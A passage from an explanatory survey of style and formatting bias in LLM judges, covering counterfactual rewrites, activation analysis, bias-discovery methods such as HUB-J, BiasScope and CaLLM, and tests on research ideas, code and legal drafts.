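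For formatting, it is simpler to have a program make the change. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) use programs to add markup to an answer without changing its words. For changes that need a language model, such as removing redundancy, they instruct the model to preserve claims and numbers, then discard any rewrite that fails an automated check. Some cues, such as a sad tone, will always need a language model because a program can't add them.

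### Why old verdicts can't replace a rewrite

Rewriting is very prone to error. Looking for style bias in verdicts that judges have already given avoids rewriting, but Shin and Sala explain why this can fail even with unlimited data. They study panels of LLM judges, where developers often treat agreement between the judges as a sign that an answer is good. The judges may also agree because they share a bias toward the same formatting.

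In a simple version of their model, a judge's score is

score = a × quality + b × style,

where a and b describe how strongly that judge responds to each. Shin and Sala prove that the scores alone may not show which part is quality and which is style. If someone swapped the two labels, the pattern of scores across the panel could be exactly the same. More judges or more answers wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the scores.

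A rewrite supplies it. If the style changes by d and the quality stays the same, the score changes by

a × quality + b × (style + d) − (a × quality + b × style) = b × d.

The quality term disappears, leaving the judge's response to style. This works only if the rewrite doesn't change the quality, so valid rewrites are essential.

VoirDire uses these differences to give less weight to patterns in the panel's scores that change with the rewrites. Shin and Sala compared it with other ways of combining judges, using open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it did best on 11 of 12 datasets. On Chatbot Arena, for example, it matched people's votes 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the next-best method. Shin and Sala used labelled examples to select the types of rewrite and tune the method, so a developer without human labels might see a smaller improvement.

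*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) shows how an edit can overturn an explanation based on correlations. Zhang and Yang studied what happens when a developer replaces a judge with a newer version of the same model. They had both versions score machine learning research proposals. The gap for each proposal is the old judge's score minus the new judge's score.

The gaps between Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's scores were fairly stable. When both judges scored the proposals again, the new gaps correlated at 0.81 with the old ones. A regression on features such as the proposal's length, its year and its reviewers' ratings explained 46% of the variation in the gaps. Length was the strongest predictor, and Gemma 4 gave longer proposals higher scores than Gemma 3 did. Zhang and Yang also name style as one of the strongest correlates, but they list no measure of style among the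 regression's features.

The obvious explanation is that length raises Gemma 4's scores more than Gemma 3's. To test this, Zhang and Yang took the 24 proposals with the most unusual gaps and had a language model edit each one in two ways. One edit shortened the text to about 69% of its length while keeping every technical claim and number. The other removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis without changing the length. Both judges then scored the original and the two edited versions three times each.

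Shortening the proposals changed the gap by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.21. Removing the rhetoric changed it by 0.04, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.15. Neither length nor rhetoric by itself seems to cause much of the disagreement. Longer proposals may have differed in some other way that the edits preserved, such as containing more technical detail.

The Gemma judges may still be sensitive to length. If both judges had taken a point off every shortened proposal, the gap between them would have stayed the same. The experiment tested why two judges disagree, and testing for length bias would require looking at each judge's scores separately. The experiment also used only 24 proposals, selected because their gaps were extreme.

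Another experiment in the study shows that edits need controls. Zhang and Yang suspected that two versions might disagree because they had different information, so they gave both the same list of facts from each proposal. This reduced the gap by 0.08 standard deviations for a pair of Qwen judges and 0.03 for the Gemma pair. But a list of general facts that revealed nothing about the proposal's quality reduced it more, by 0.17 and 0.11. Without that control, they might have credited the facts from the proposal with an effect that any added list could produce. Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues found that a note describing an assistant as a refugee or a woman changed no more verdicts than one calling it a software engineer.

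### Looking inside the judge

Rewrites can also help locate a bias inside a model. Xu and colleagues (*Inside the Unfair Judge*, July 2026) altered answers to 4,500 questions with seven kinds of cue. Some changed the writing through padding, tone or citations. Others added a note, for example that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version, and no cue involved formatting.

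Seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, scored the answers from 1 to 10. Averaged over the cues, the unfavourable versions lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge, while the favourable ones raised them by at most 0.24. The effect varied widely between cues. For Llama 3.1 8B, notes like the one about unhappy reviewers lowered scores by 1.56 points, while an unfavourable tone lowered them by only 0.07. Tone had a strong effect in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, but they used different judges, different rewrites and pairwise comparisons, any of which could explain the difference.

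Xu and colleagues then examined the activations of three open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. For each cue, Xu and colleagues took cases in which the cue had clearly changed the score, compared the activations for the original and altered inputs, and looked for a direction that the differences had in common.

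Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations are (2, 5) for the original input and (5, 4) for the altered one. The difference is (3, −1). If the differences for many pairs point roughly the same way, their typical difference gives the direction associated with that cue. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way.

The next step was to change the activations while the model was judging:

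new activations = old activations + α × direction,

where α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction while the model read an unaltered answer shifted its score as the cue would have done. Subtracting it while the model read an altered answer brought the score back close to its original level. The text was the same in both cases, so the judge's score changed without any edit to the answer.

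To check whether any large enough disturbance would change the score, Xu and colleagues added random directions of the same size, which shifted scores by less than a tenth as much. They also tried the direction for one cue on another. It was less than half as effective as the cue's own direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times as effective as a random one, so the cues seem to share part of their effect inside the model.

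The directions could also help predict biased scores. A simple classifier used them to estimate whether an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, its AUC was 0.82, meaning that it gave an answer that lost at least a point a higher risk than one that didn't 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model given only the text had an AUC of 0.63. A developer could use the classifier's estimates to send doubtful cases to a person, but would need access to the judge's activations, which commercial providers don't usually offer.

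These experiments add evidence that a judge reacts systematically to a cue and that changing a specific part of its internal state is enough to reproduce the reaction. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the judge normally reaches its biased scores this way, and it could reach the same scores in other ways.

Researchers also can't tell from activations whether the rewrites changed only style. If a padded answer is harder to follow, the direction that Xu and colleagues found for padding may partly represent poor clarity, and subtracting it would still raise the score. Their human check of the padded and re-toned answers makes this less likely, and they inserted the notes without changing a word of the answer. For formatting, researchers would first need pairs of answers whose content they trust.

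## Finding biases that nobody has listed

JudgeBiasBench, CALM and the other tests so far all start from a cue someone has thought of. CALM, for example, doesn't test formatting, so a judge could do well on it and still prefer the decorated Moon answer. Adding formatting would fix this, but judges may also respond to features nobody has named. In 2026, researchers looked for such features in cases where judges and people disagree, and had a language model propose some. They also tried correcting judges' errors without naming the cause.

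### Mining disagreements with people

HUB-J, a method from Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from human verdicts. *Auditing the Judge*, the November 2026 preprint that introduces it, describes three steps:

1. Collect cases in which people and an LLM judge preferred different answers, and look for features that could explain the judge's choices.
2. Take cases in which people and the judge agreed, edit the answers to change one of those features, and count how often the judge's verdict changes.
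3. Estimate each feature's effect with a regression and subtract it from the judge's verdicts.

The second step is necessary because disagreements alone can't show that a feature matters. Suppose the judge chose an answer with a list in 80% of the cases where people disagreed with it. If it also chose an answer with a list in 80% of the cases where people agreed with it, lists don't explain its mistakes. Editing the answers tests the feature directly.

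The figures here come from a news report, EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. The team used 1,830 cases, from five public preference datasets, in which people unanimously disagreed with LLM judges. The reversal rate is the share of verdicts that changed after the edit, averaged across the judges.

| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
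| Implementation focus | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when an edit turned answers into comprehensive lists. In a separate test on cases not used in the discovery step, it reversed 36.6% when the length of the answers changed.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because judges also change some verdicts by chance. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when nothing had been edited. For a judge like that, the rates for jargon and narrative structure could be entirely noise. The rate for lists is too high to dismiss as noise, but a neutral rewrite might also have reversed some of those verdicts, and EconoTimes reports no reversal rate for neutral rewrites.

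Some of the five features may also involve more than style. An edit can make an answer's tone more professional without changing its claims, but adding "implementation focus" probably changes them. If someone asks how to store passwords, one answer might explain why a website should store only a scrambled version of each password, while another supplies the code to do it. The code adds substance, and a person building a website may be right to prefer it. "Comprehensive list" combines layout with completeness, so an edit that turns four points into seven changes what the answer claims. The two features with the highest rates are therefore the two most likely to involve substance, and their rates measure style bias only if the edits added no claims.

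It is still useful to know when a judge favors code more than people do. The judge has misjudged what the user wanted, which is different from a bias toward headings, and stripping the formatting from answers wouldn't fix it.

The correction in the third step resembles AlpacaEval's. EconoTimes reports that HUB-J's adjustment corrected only about 31.8% of the bias-driven shifts. This may be partly because a single estimate per feature can't fit every question. In Soumik's test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown for maths but had no preference for creative writing.

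### A teacher model that proposes biases

Looking for disagreements requires a large stock of human verdicts. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, published in February 2026, replaced this step with a second language model, the teacher. They started with a list of seven known biases, including length and position, and repeated the following procedure up to four times:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it appeals to a randomly chosen bias from the list. It has to keep the final answer word for word.
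2. The judge compares the rewritten answer with the better one and explains its choice.
3. Whenever the judge is wrong, it gets a second prompt asking it to defend that choice in more detail.
4. The teacher reads the judge's explanations, decides whether a bias caused the mistake, and names and defines it. It then merges biases that are too similar.
5. To test each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers. If the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the original pairs, the bias joins the list.

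The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B. The pairs in the first step came from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 human-checked comparisons. The judges were seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's best models.

| Judge | Biases kept | Errors on original JudgeBench pairs | Average errors on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
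| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points on average. Some of the new biases are useful additions to the usual lists. For example, Qwen3-8B's error rate was about ten points higher when the wrong answer looked more precise than it was, which Lai and colleagues call accuracy bias.

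The number of biases means much less, because a bias qualifies if it raises the error rate at all, even by one pair in 620. "Moral licensing", in which an ethical disclaimer makes harmful advice seem acceptable, qualified because Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%. But in later rounds, the same judge's error rate on the original pairs was also 37.1%. If the error rate varies by chance from run to run, a bias with no effect will qualify nearly half the time.

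Some of the biases also overlap. Qwen3-8B's 14 include "educational value bias", "educational bias", "explanation bias" and "elaboration bias", which are all mainly a preference for more detail. The average for this judge also includes length bias, which was on the starting list. Other entries describe ordinary mistakes. "Numerical bias" covers calculation errors, and "algorithm misidentification bias" means the judge confused one algorithm with another.

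The number of biases found also depends on the teacher. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lai and colleagues kept 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. They also found more biases when they used more pairs. They conclude from the three Qwen2.5 models that stronger judges have fewer biases. That may be true, but a stronger judge also makes fewer mistakes, so the teacher has fewer explanations to find biases in.

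### Aesthetic bias and the effect of length

In a separate run, Lai and colleagues started the procedure with a list of five social biases, such as gender stereotypes, to test whether it would find more social biases. It found almost none, but it did find an "aesthetic bias" in two of the three judges, although neither formatting nor appearance was on the starting list. For Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's definition of this beauty bias was a preference for "visually appealing or well-formatted" answers, even if they have minor functional issues.

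For Mistral-7B, the teacher also used the name "aesthetic bias" for a preference for descriptive or dramatic text, which has more to do with wording than with layout. Two judges with an "aesthetic bias" may therefore not share a weakness, and a developer would need to read the definitions before comparing them. Lai and colleagues don't report how many extra errors either version caused, but they do for a similar "formatting bias" in Qwen3-8B, which raised the error rate from 36.6% to 40.5%, or about 24 more misjudged pairs.

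Because the teacher, a language model, rewrites the answers, this method shares the problems of counterfactual rewriting. Most obviously, the teacher may fix a mistake in the incorrect answer. Lai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check whether the two final answers in a pair matched. They matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This increase of about two points can't explain the average effect of 6.9 points, but it could explain the weakest biases.

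Length is harder to rule out. On RewardBench, the rewrites made the worse answers about 30% longer. To remove this advantage, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length.

| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten | Rewritten, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% wrong | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% wrong | 54.7% | 36.1% |

The paper emphasizes that the judges still made more errors on the shortened answers than on the originals, by 2.2 points on average, and concludes that length isn't the main cause. But the increase was about 20 points before the answers were shortened, so nearly all of it disappeared. Cutting an answer can also remove its ending, which makes it less convincing whatever its style. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from length, and many of the separately named biases may partly be verbosity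 bias.

Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten rewrites of each JudgeBench pair, kept those that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders, and removed faulty pairs by hand, which left 1,178 of 6,200. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on JudgeBench to 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro. The best of the five judges, Doubao-Seed-1.6, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. On average, the error rate rose by 25.9 percentage points.

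That increase overstates the effect of bias. Qwen3-32B would have misjudged some of the original pairs anyway, and the filter favours rewrites of those pairs. Those pairs are probably hard for other judges too. JudgeBench-Pro is useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but GPT-4o's error rate of 74.7% doesn't mean that style changes its verdict on three-quarters of pairs.

### Correcting a judge without naming the bias

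CaLLM, a method from October 2026, corrects biases without listing them first. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a bias as a mistake in the judge's confidence that affects a particular group of comparisons.

A judge is well calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 70% of the comparisons where the judge gives that answer a 70% chance. This can be true overall and false within groups. Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 70% chance in each of 200 comparisons:

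| Group | Comparisons | People prefer the first answer | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 100 | 55% | 15 points too high |
| First answer is shorter | 100 | 85% | 15 points too low |
| All | 200 | 70% | None |

The errors cancel in the total, so an overall check would miss them. Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to be right within every group in a large collection, at each level of confidence. Here it would lower the judge's confidence to 55% for the first group and raise it to 85% for the second.

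The groups of comparisons don't need names. A language model converts the two answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which capture many of their features. An algorithm receives a compressed version of the difference between the embeddings, along with the judge's confidence and a set of human verdicts. It looks for regions of similar comparisons where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, and corrects the confidence there without changing the judge.

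The researchers prove a limit on the bias that can remain in any group, whether or not anyone has named it. For comparisons at a similar level of confidence, it simplifies to

remaining bias ≤ (t + λφ + ψχ) / p.

The terms are:

- t is the error that the algorithm tolerates.
- λ is the part of the judge's error that the numbers don't capture, and φ is the part of the group's membership that they don't capture.
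- ψ measures how poorly the algorithm approximates the group using those numbers, and χ measures the systematic error that it could still find in them.
- p is the group's share of the comparisons.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if the pattern of the judge's errors can be recovered from the embeddings. Suppose a judge overrates answers with headings, and the embeddings contain no trace of headings or of anything that goes with them. Both λ and φ could then be large, and the bias could remain. In one constructed case, a judge is perfectly calibrated overall but its bias is exactly λφ / p, so no better proof could remove that term in general. Because λ and φ are multiplied, the term can be small if either one is small. For example, the embeddings might not show which answers have headings but still show where the judge goes wrong. Dividing by p makes the guarantee weaker for rare groups.

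If a developer already suspects that headings bias the judge, adding a feature that records headings reduces φ and ψ to zero, leaving only t / p. Lists of known biases are therefore still useful.

In tests on five datasets, with the 2026 open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM lowered the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. Other methods, including AlpacaEval's length correction, lowered it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups reduced the remaining error for length by about a third on average. The judge's agreement with people also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

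The results depend on the number of human verdicts. On PKU, a dataset of 73,900 comparisons, CaLLM reduced the calibration error for position to 2.8%. On MT-Bench, which has 709 comparisons, the error was still 13.4%. None of the three named biases was about formatting, so the tests don't show how well CaLLM corrects beauty bias.

The CaLLM paper acknowledges that its method doesn't identify causes. If a judge is overconfident about long answers because those answers tend to contain unsupported claims, correcting for length may work even though length has no effect of its own. The correction is still suitable for predicting what people will prefer, but a developer who wants to know whether adding a heading would change the verdict has to edit the answer and run the judge again.

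### When the people may be wrong

Both HUB-J and CaLLM treat human preference as the standard. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, the 2025 study that compared judges with Arena voters, sets out what this means for a correction. It models a judge's score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature,

where β sets the scale and γ is the extra weight that the judge gives to a feature. A γ of zero means that the judge treats the feature as people do, not that it ignores it.

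Suppose β is 1, people give an answer 0.3 extra points for a list and the judge gives it 0.5. Then γ is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 makes the judge match people. Subtracting the full 0.5 removes the judge's preference for lists, but it then scores them 0.3 points lower than people do, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3. Which correction is right depends on whether the 0.3 reflects a real benefit to readers. According to the study, a gap between people and judges may reflect a fault in the judge, a harmless difference or a human bias.

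Its method can test only features that a researcher supplies, such as length or sentiment. But it gives each γ a margin of error and recommends a stricter threshold when testing many features at once, which would have removed some of the weaker biases from BiasScope's lists.

Requiring people to be unanimous, as HUB-J does, rules out many careless verdicts. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will all be right on 51.2% of comparisons and all wrong on 0.8%. If a judge is also right 80% of the time, independently of them, the raters are wrong in only about 6% of the cases where they unanimously contradict it. If the judge is right 95% of the time, that share rises to 23%. Disagreement with the raters is therefore weaker evidence of a judge's error when the judge is more accurate.

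Unanimity helps much less when people share a bias. If all three raters like bold type, their agreement may only reflect that taste, as Chatbot Arena's votes might. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated this situation. When the humans had a bias that the LLM lacked, a better LLM agreed with them less. When both had the same bias, the LLM agreed with the humans by repeating their errors. No test that relies on human labels can detect such shared errors. HUB-J would therefore miss a preference for lists that people and judges share to the same degree, and CaLLM would preserve it.

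BiasScope avoids this problem because JudgeBench has correct answers, but BiasScope's final test can't cover essays, advice or other open requests. On those requests, judges may disagree without either being wrong. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined pairs of answers selected because 21 LLM judges disagreed about the winner. Two judges agreed on the winner only 49.8% of the time, but agreed 84.3% of the time on which answer was better on an attribute such as harmfulness. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes. Two judges may therefore identify the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Different weighting doesn't explain every disagreement, though. Judges that chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy, and when they disagree about that, at least one of them may be wrong.

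The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* (August 2026) found large disagreements between pools of annotators on individual items, which small leaderboards can hide. A feature that looks like a judge's bias to one group of raters might match another group's preference.

Keeping only unanimous cases avoids some of this uncertainty, but it also removes the close calls, where style may matter most, since Ye and colleagues found that cues changed judges' verdicts more often when the answers were closer in quality. Including contested cases creates a different problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that combining conflicting human ratings into one label can make a judge seem to match or surpass people. Once the researchers compared people with an equivalent combined label, people outperformed the judges overall on all three benchmarks.

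## Judging research ideas, program code and legal writing

Human verdicts are a weak standard when the raters disagree or share the LLM judge's taste. Research ideas, programs and legal judgments should be assessed on something other than taste, because an idea has to be sound, a program has to work, and a legal judgment has to apply the right law. LLM judges should therefore be better able to ignore style in these fields than in others, if they can do so at all.

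### Research ideas in fifteen versions

Automated research systems produce far more ideas than anyone can test, so developers use LLM judges to pick the ones worth pursuing. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a benchmark called SciStyleBench to check what those judges respond to. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and used DeepSeek-V3 to prepare 15 versions of each:

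- Three are neutral: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change only the style. They are wordier, more visionary or more confident, or they stress the idea's novelty or its applications.
- Three change the substance. A "hollow" version loses its support but stays persuasive, a "flawed" one gains logical weaknesses, and an "enriched" one gains information.
- Four are mixtures, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence.

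The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. They did this once with no other context, once with titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the same field, and once with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for that idea.

The style bias index (SBI) is the average size of the change in score when only the style changes. Its formula subtracts the plain version's score twice, but this cancels out:

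|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)| = |styled − paraphrase|.

The substance recognition rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the stronger idea higher, for example the plain version over the flawed one. The adversarial win rate (AWR) is the same share, counted only over pairs in which the stronger idea is in plain prose and the weaker one has persuasive packaging.

A low SBI is a good sign only if the SRR and AWR are high, because a judge that gives every idea the same score gets 0 on all three. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, came close to this with the fixed pool of papers. Its SBI was 0.08, and its SRR and AWR were both 0.

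The table shows averages across the three settings. The number after each arrow is the result with a style-aware module that Ji and colleagues developed. All four judges are open models much weaker than today's best.

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
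| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

Without the module, the four judges averaged 0.57 on SBI, 0.50 on SRR and 0.55 on AWR. Llama accounts for much of this poor performance; the other three judges averaged 0.62 on SRR and 0.70 on AWR.

These rates are also less precise than their published standard errors suggest. The values given for SRR and AWR equal p(1 − p) / 100, which is the variance of a share p measured on 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of that, so a rate near 50% for one judge in one setting has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

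SBI counts random variation in a judge's scores as style bias. If a judge's score for the same text varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, its SBI would average about 0.56 even if style had no effect on its scores. Ji and colleagues don't report an SBI for repeated runs of unchanged text. The index also ignores the sign of each change, so it doesn't show which styles raised scores and which lowered them.

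Clarity scores moved most, by 1.19 points, followed by feasibility scores, by 0.70. Clarity is the only criterion that style should affect, since a wordy version may well be less clear. If these figures cover the same judges and settings as the overall SBI, then scores for novelty, significance and rigor moved by only about 0.3 points on average.

### Context, rankings and the style-aware module

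Context made the judges less sensitive to style but no better at recognizing substance. With retrieved papers, their average SBI fell from 0.73 to 0.32, while SRR fell from 0.54 to 0.44 and AWR from 0.58 to 0.53. The change was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose SBI fell from 0.49 to 0.20 and SRR from 0.76 to 0.40, most likely because its scores for different versions moved closer together. The fixed pool of papers had smaller effects.

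Changing only the style shifted an idea's rank by 1.9 places on average, compared with 2.9 for changes in substance and 3.7 for a mix of the two. Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain-version list. The top 5 changed by 4.6% and the top 30 by 15.9%, or nearly five ideas.

Every idea in a given ranking had the same style, so an equal bonus for all of them would not have changed the ranking. The test therefore detects only differences in how much the style affected each idea. A researcher who hypes one idea against 599 plain ones might gain more. However, scoring the plain versions twice might also have changed the ranking somewhat.

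The module is a small trained model that takes each idea and gives the judge notes on its style, how far that style is from neutral, and what not to reward. The judge is unchanged. On average, the module raised SRR to 0.76 and AWR to 0.90, but it lowered SBI only to 0.50, and the two larger judges became more sensitive to style. Part of the gain may come from the module doing some of the judging, since its notes can include whether a change is stylistic or substantive.

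As with JudgeBiasBench, a judge can do well on AWR simply by penalizing the persuasive style. This seems to have happened when a general-purpose LLM supplied the notes. Qwen3.5-4B then reached a perfect AWR, but its SBI doubled to 1.28 and its SRR fell to 0.50. Merely prompting the judges to consider the influence of style changed little.

As with other rewrites, some of DeepSeek-V3's may alter the idea. Two annotators found that the substance was unchanged in about 93% of the pairs they checked. The rate was lowest for the version that combined vision, novelty and applications, where 5 of 40 rewrites changed the substance and 7 changed the perceived quality.

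### Confident papers and hedged ones

An October 2026 study of peer review does show the direction of the effect, and it used newer judges. Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (unrelated to Wu and Aji's similarly titled paper), had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in two versions, one more confident and one more hesitant. Six LLM judges then reviewed each version separately.

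| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

The three open models also preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their hesitant one. Its average scores for the two versions differed by just 0.4 points out of 10, but they lay on either side of the acceptance threshold of 4.5, where a small change can reverse a decision. Rewriting the papers to sound more or less like a native English speaker's had no significant effect on any of the six judges.

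Hesitant wording seems to have lowered the judges' scores more than confident wording raised them. All six judges scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. However, the hesitant rewrites changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6.

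This may not be purely a matter of style. "The method improves accuracy" and "the method may improve accuracy" make different claims, and a reviewer could reasonably find the second less impressive. Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the scope and meaning of every claim, and their automatic checks suggest it mostly did. But an automatic measure of factual consistency was lowest for the hesitant versions, and it rose when the researchers removed the hedges and other markers of confidence.

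### Programs that behave the same

With program code, it is possible to test whether a change of style altered the substance. For example, renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't affect what the program does, and running it on test inputs can confirm this.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on code in five programming languages. For each language, the researchers collected 200 beginner-level contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution, and removed all comments from the code. They then made six changes that didn't affect how the programs ran. The judge saw the problem and the program, reasoned about them, and decided whether the program was correct.

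The table gives the share of Python programs that two judges from 2024 accepted as correct.

| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 64% | 19% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92% | 49% | 83% | 35% |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 85% | 39% | 63% | 19% |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 80% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
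| Comments that misdescribe the program | 61% | 18% | 49% | 15% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87% | 45% | 73% | 31% |
| One unused function | 78% | 33% | 61% | 20% |

Any systematic difference between the first row and the others is an error. The pattern was similar in all five languages, and the larger models weren't reliably more robust. GPT-4o's worst result was in Java, where misleading comments lowered its acceptance of correct programs from 87% to 60%.

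The largest effects came from comments, which are not just style. The comment "Correct code" is a claim about the program, and a misleading comment is a defect that a human reviewer would want fixed. But the judges only had to decide whether the program did its job, which comments don't affect. Variable names and unused functions are closer to style and had smaller effects. Averaged over judges and languages, they changed accuracy by 4.3 and 3.1 percentage points respectively, compared with 15.3 for misleading comments.

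The random names made most judges more lenient. Moon and colleagues suggest this is because long names look sophisticated. Meaningless names may also make a program harder to follow, and a judge that can't find a bug may treat the program as correct. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* offers some support for this explanation. In that 2026 study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about how programs run fell from 99% to about 76% after the variables were renamed.

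Larger amounts of padding had a clearer effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash originally accepted 37% of the incorrect Python programs, but it accepted 53% after Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions. This looks like verbosity bias, although the extra code may also have hidden the bugs.

Moon and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging. The model reasoned through what the program would do with each input, without running it. With this step, misleading comments lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3 percentage points instead of 11. The comment "correct code" had almost as much effect as before, raising acceptance of correct programs by 8 points and of wrong ones by 7. Overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8% because the judge rejected more correct programs. Running the tests would have removed the comments' influence, since comments don't affect how a program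 runs.

Presentation can affect a verdict even when the program stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only the judge's prompt. Irrelevant material in the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing software tests from 77% to 63%.

Newer judges may make the opposite error and reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. The test didn't vary style, so it doesn't show whether newer models are still misled by a reassuring comment.

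### Three judgments and two sets of marks

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment in a fictional case. The official committee marked the drafts, giving up to 90 points for substance and 10 for language. GPT-4o also marked them, using the committee's criteria and a key with the correct legal analysis.

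| Author of the draft | Committee: substance | Committee: language | GPT-4o: substance | GPT-4o: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 80 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 7 | 82 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 3 | 77 | 8 |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. The committee failed all three drafts, with totals of 37, 30 and 8. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85. The gap was widest for the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every draft 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every draft 28.

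Even the committee found the drafts convincing at first. GPT-4.1's draft in particular had the format and tone of a real ruling, and one of the judges said that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The draft invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case and supported its argument with irrelevant rulings. Claude's draft cited provisions that don't exist.

Legal judgments have a standard structure and vocabulary, and a human candidate who has mastered them has usually studied the law too. Experienced readers can therefore learn to treat professional form as a sign of competence. This habit misleads them when a language model reproduces the form but gets the law wrong. The committee corrected its first impression by checking the reasoning.

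Karp and colleagues say that GPT-4o overvalued style and verbosity. Polish is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4o gave Bielik's draft 85 points even though the committee described it as a schematic outline without the required formal elements. GPT-4o also failed to use the correct allocation of legal costs, which was in its key. The committee found that all three drafts got these costs wrong.

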